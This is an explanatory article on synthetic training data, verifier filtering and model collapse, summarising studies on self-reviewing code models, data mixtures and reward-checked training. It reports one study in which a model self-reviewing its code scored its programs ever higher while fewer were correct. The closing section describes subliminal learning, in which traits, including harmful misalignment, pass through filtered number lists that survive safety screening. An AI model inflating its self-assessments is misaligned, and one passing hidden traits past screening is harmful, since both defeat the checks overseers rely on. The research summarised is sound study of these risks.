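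Feng and colleagues also work out how good a verifier has to be when each question has two possible answers. Let φ be the share of right answers that the verifier keeps and ψ the share of wrong answers that it keeps. With unlimited data, the next model learns the task perfectly if the share of wrong answers before filtering is below

1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

This condition means that the verifier keeps more right answers than wrong ones. If it keeps more wrong ones, the next model learns to give wrong answers.

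The verifier can be quite poor and still accept more right answers than wrong ones. The AI judge in the StrongDM example accepts 99 per cent of good results and 30 per cent of bad ones, so most of the answers it accepts are right as long as fewer than 1 / (1 + 0.30/0.99), or about 77 per cent, of the original answers are wrong. If 700 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it accepts 297 right ones and 210 wrong ones.

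Feng and colleagues tested this idea on the eigenvalue task. A model trained on ten million unfiltered answers did worse than the original model, even though it had seen 50 times as many examples. With perfect filtering, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model could outperform the original even when the verifier let through about half of the wrong answers.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better verifier. In a second experiment, Llama 2 wrote summaries of news articles, and other models trained on a selection of those summaries. When the stronger Llama 3 chose the summaries, the trained models did about as well as with a random selection, and worse than when Llama 2 chose. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured summaries that were easy to learn from. Llama 2 also had access to articles it hadn't seen in training, so some of the improvement came from new human writing.

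### When the verifier shares the mistake

Feng and colleagues' condition uses overall averages, which can hide mistakes that the writer and the verifier share. Suppose the writer is a model that calculates the Massachusetts tax on 1,000 garments, of which 20 cost more than $175. It gets all the cheaper ones right but misapplies the rule to ten of the expensive ones. The verifier misapplies the rule in the same way, so it keeps those ten wrong answers and rejects the right answers for the other ten expensive garments.

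The verifier keeps 980 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so the filtered data is 99 per cent correct. But every remaining example of an expensive garment is wrong. A model trained on this data would learn that the misreading is correct, even though the original model got it right half the time.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear regression that a model repeatedly trained on output filtered by a verifier eventually settles on the verifier's own estimate. If that estimate is slightly wrong, the model may improve at first and then get worse.

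For example, suppose the verifier believes that the tax threshold is $180 instead of $175, while the model starts with $165. If each round closes half of the gap between them, the model's threshold changes as follows:

| Round | Model's threshold | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $165.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | $172.50 | $2.50 |
| 2 | $176.25 | $1.25 |
| 3 | $178.13 | $3.13 |
| Long run | $180.00 | $5.00 |

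A developer who looked only at the first two rounds would conclude that the method worked. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) makes the general point that filtering serves more to "relocate" collapse towards the verifier's own errors than to eliminate it.

A good verifier can still help a great deal. Yi and colleagues trained a model on only 500 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on the tenth of its own output that a verifier rated best. It scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. But the verifier had learned from those 60,000 images, so it passed on information from real data. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

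A verifier can also reduce variety by rejecting good but unfamiliar examples. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital or bank that can compare generated data only with its own records. It keeps what resembles those records and throws away cases that are common elsewhere. The paper proves that, for normal distributions, variety then shrinks towards zero even if the organisation keeps all its old data. In the paper's experiments, combining information from several organisations reduced the loss of variety without requiring them to share raw records.

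A company that keeps only generated code that closely resembles its existing programs might similarly discard a correct but unusual solution, such as one for a processor the company doesn't use yet.

Training entirely on synthetic data doesn't always lead to collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model in such a network can remain stable while learning only from other models' output, provided those models are stable. One of them can be a fixed older model, though a model trained on its output would also inherit its mistakes.

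### Experiments on code

Code seems well suited to filtering because a computer can run it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested three approaches. In each round, a model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. The first approach used no filter, the second used fixed checks, such as whether the code compiled and met certain quality rules, and the third had the model judge its own code.

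All the versions ended up worse than the starting model on standard programming tests. The fixed checks kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline. Self-review sometimes looked good early on but later stopped filtering effectively. In the clearest case, the model scored its programs higher and higher while fewer of them were correct.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs and 40 are right. A fixed check that accepts 90 per cent of right programs and 30 per cent of wrong ones keeps 36 right and 18 wrong, so two-thirds of the training set is right. A reviewer that accepts everything leaves the share at 40 per cent. Song and colleagues prove that self-review also leaves the share unchanged once the model accepts all its own output equally.

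The experiment has two limits. Most of the tests used SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, although larger and newer models also declined without a filter. The fixed checks didn't test whether a program gave the right answers, and even the function that taxes the whole price of a coat compiles. The results therefore show that checking whether code compiles and is tidy is not enough, but they provide little evidence about filtering with a good test suite.

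*Terminal-Universe* (2026) gives some evidence on stricter filtering, from training a model on records of a stronger model carrying out command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, keeping only the attempts that passed a check raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4, with about half as many records. On an easier set, filtering made almost no difference, with scores of 56.0 and 56.4. Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so even the larger gain is uncertain. It is safer to conclude that the failed attempts added little or nothing. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show what would happen after repeated rounds.

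### How developers use synthetic data

Developers now produce much of their synthetic data deliberately, rather than just collecting AI text from the web. Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, puts synthetic data at 40 per cent of the main training mixture and web pages rewritten by a model at another 15 per cent. Phi-4 performed well for its size, which suggests that a large share of synthetic data does not necessarily ruin a model.

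The best share of synthetic data depends on its kind. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained many models on different mixtures of synthetic and ordinary text. Rewritten web text worked best at around 30 per cent of the mixture. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than ordinary text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on ordinary text, and training on artificial textbooks alone gave clearly worse results in many subjects. These experiments covered one generation of training, so they don't rule out a gradual loss over many generations.

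Another common method is to train a model on tasks that a program can mark. The model attempts a problem many times, the program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The program can be a test suite for code or a proof kernel for mathematics. As Yi and colleagues note, this works only in fields where a computer can clearly check the answers.

The model learns from its own output here too, but the marking program adds information from outside. Any fault in the marking can become part of the training. If a test expects a tax of $12.50 on a $200 coat, the model learns to produce that answer. Charoosaei and colleagues studied tests that pass on faulty code and fail on correct code. Such tests would harm a single project, but as training material they could teach the fault to a model that thousands of projects use.

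Even perfect checking doesn't preserve variety, because if two solutions both pass, one can still gradually disappear. That would do little harm to a user who needs one working program, but it could make several programs from the same model more likely to fail together.

### What filters can miss

All these filters check examples one at a time. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) shows that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait.

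In a well-known experiment, researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. When they trained a fresh copy of the same model on these lists and asked for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training. Lists from a model without the instruction had no such effect. They found similar results when the first model wrote code or step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems.

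Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers had a model produce lists of numbers after it had learned to write insecure code and, as a result, gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but a copy trained on the remaining lists still gave harmful answers to some ordinary questions.

The transfer mostly failed when the two models had different origins. A mathematical result in the paper helps to explain this. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same parameters, and a little extra training changes the teacher's by δ. For a given input, let J be the table that converts a small change in parameters into a change in output. The teacher's output then changes by Jδ. If the student takes one small training step to imitate that output, its parameters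 move in the direction JᵀJδ, where Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the two changes is

δ · (JᵀJδ) = |Jδ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change on any input. Training on a list of numbers can therefore move the student towards the owl-loving teacher. If the two models start with different parameters, each has its own J, and the argument no longer holds.

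The result covers only one very small step, and it doesn't show which traits will transfer or how strongly. The experiments also used fairly artificial training sets, each from a single teacher. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that the effect is fragile. It depended largely on a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things, and even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

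A developer can reduce the risk by using a teacher from a different model family, much as it helps to have code checked by something that didn't write it. That requires knowing where the training data came from, which is often impossible for code from the public web. Running the code wouldn't reveal such a trait, because a program that carries it can still be correct. Other training data can also pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found in Anthropic's *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.
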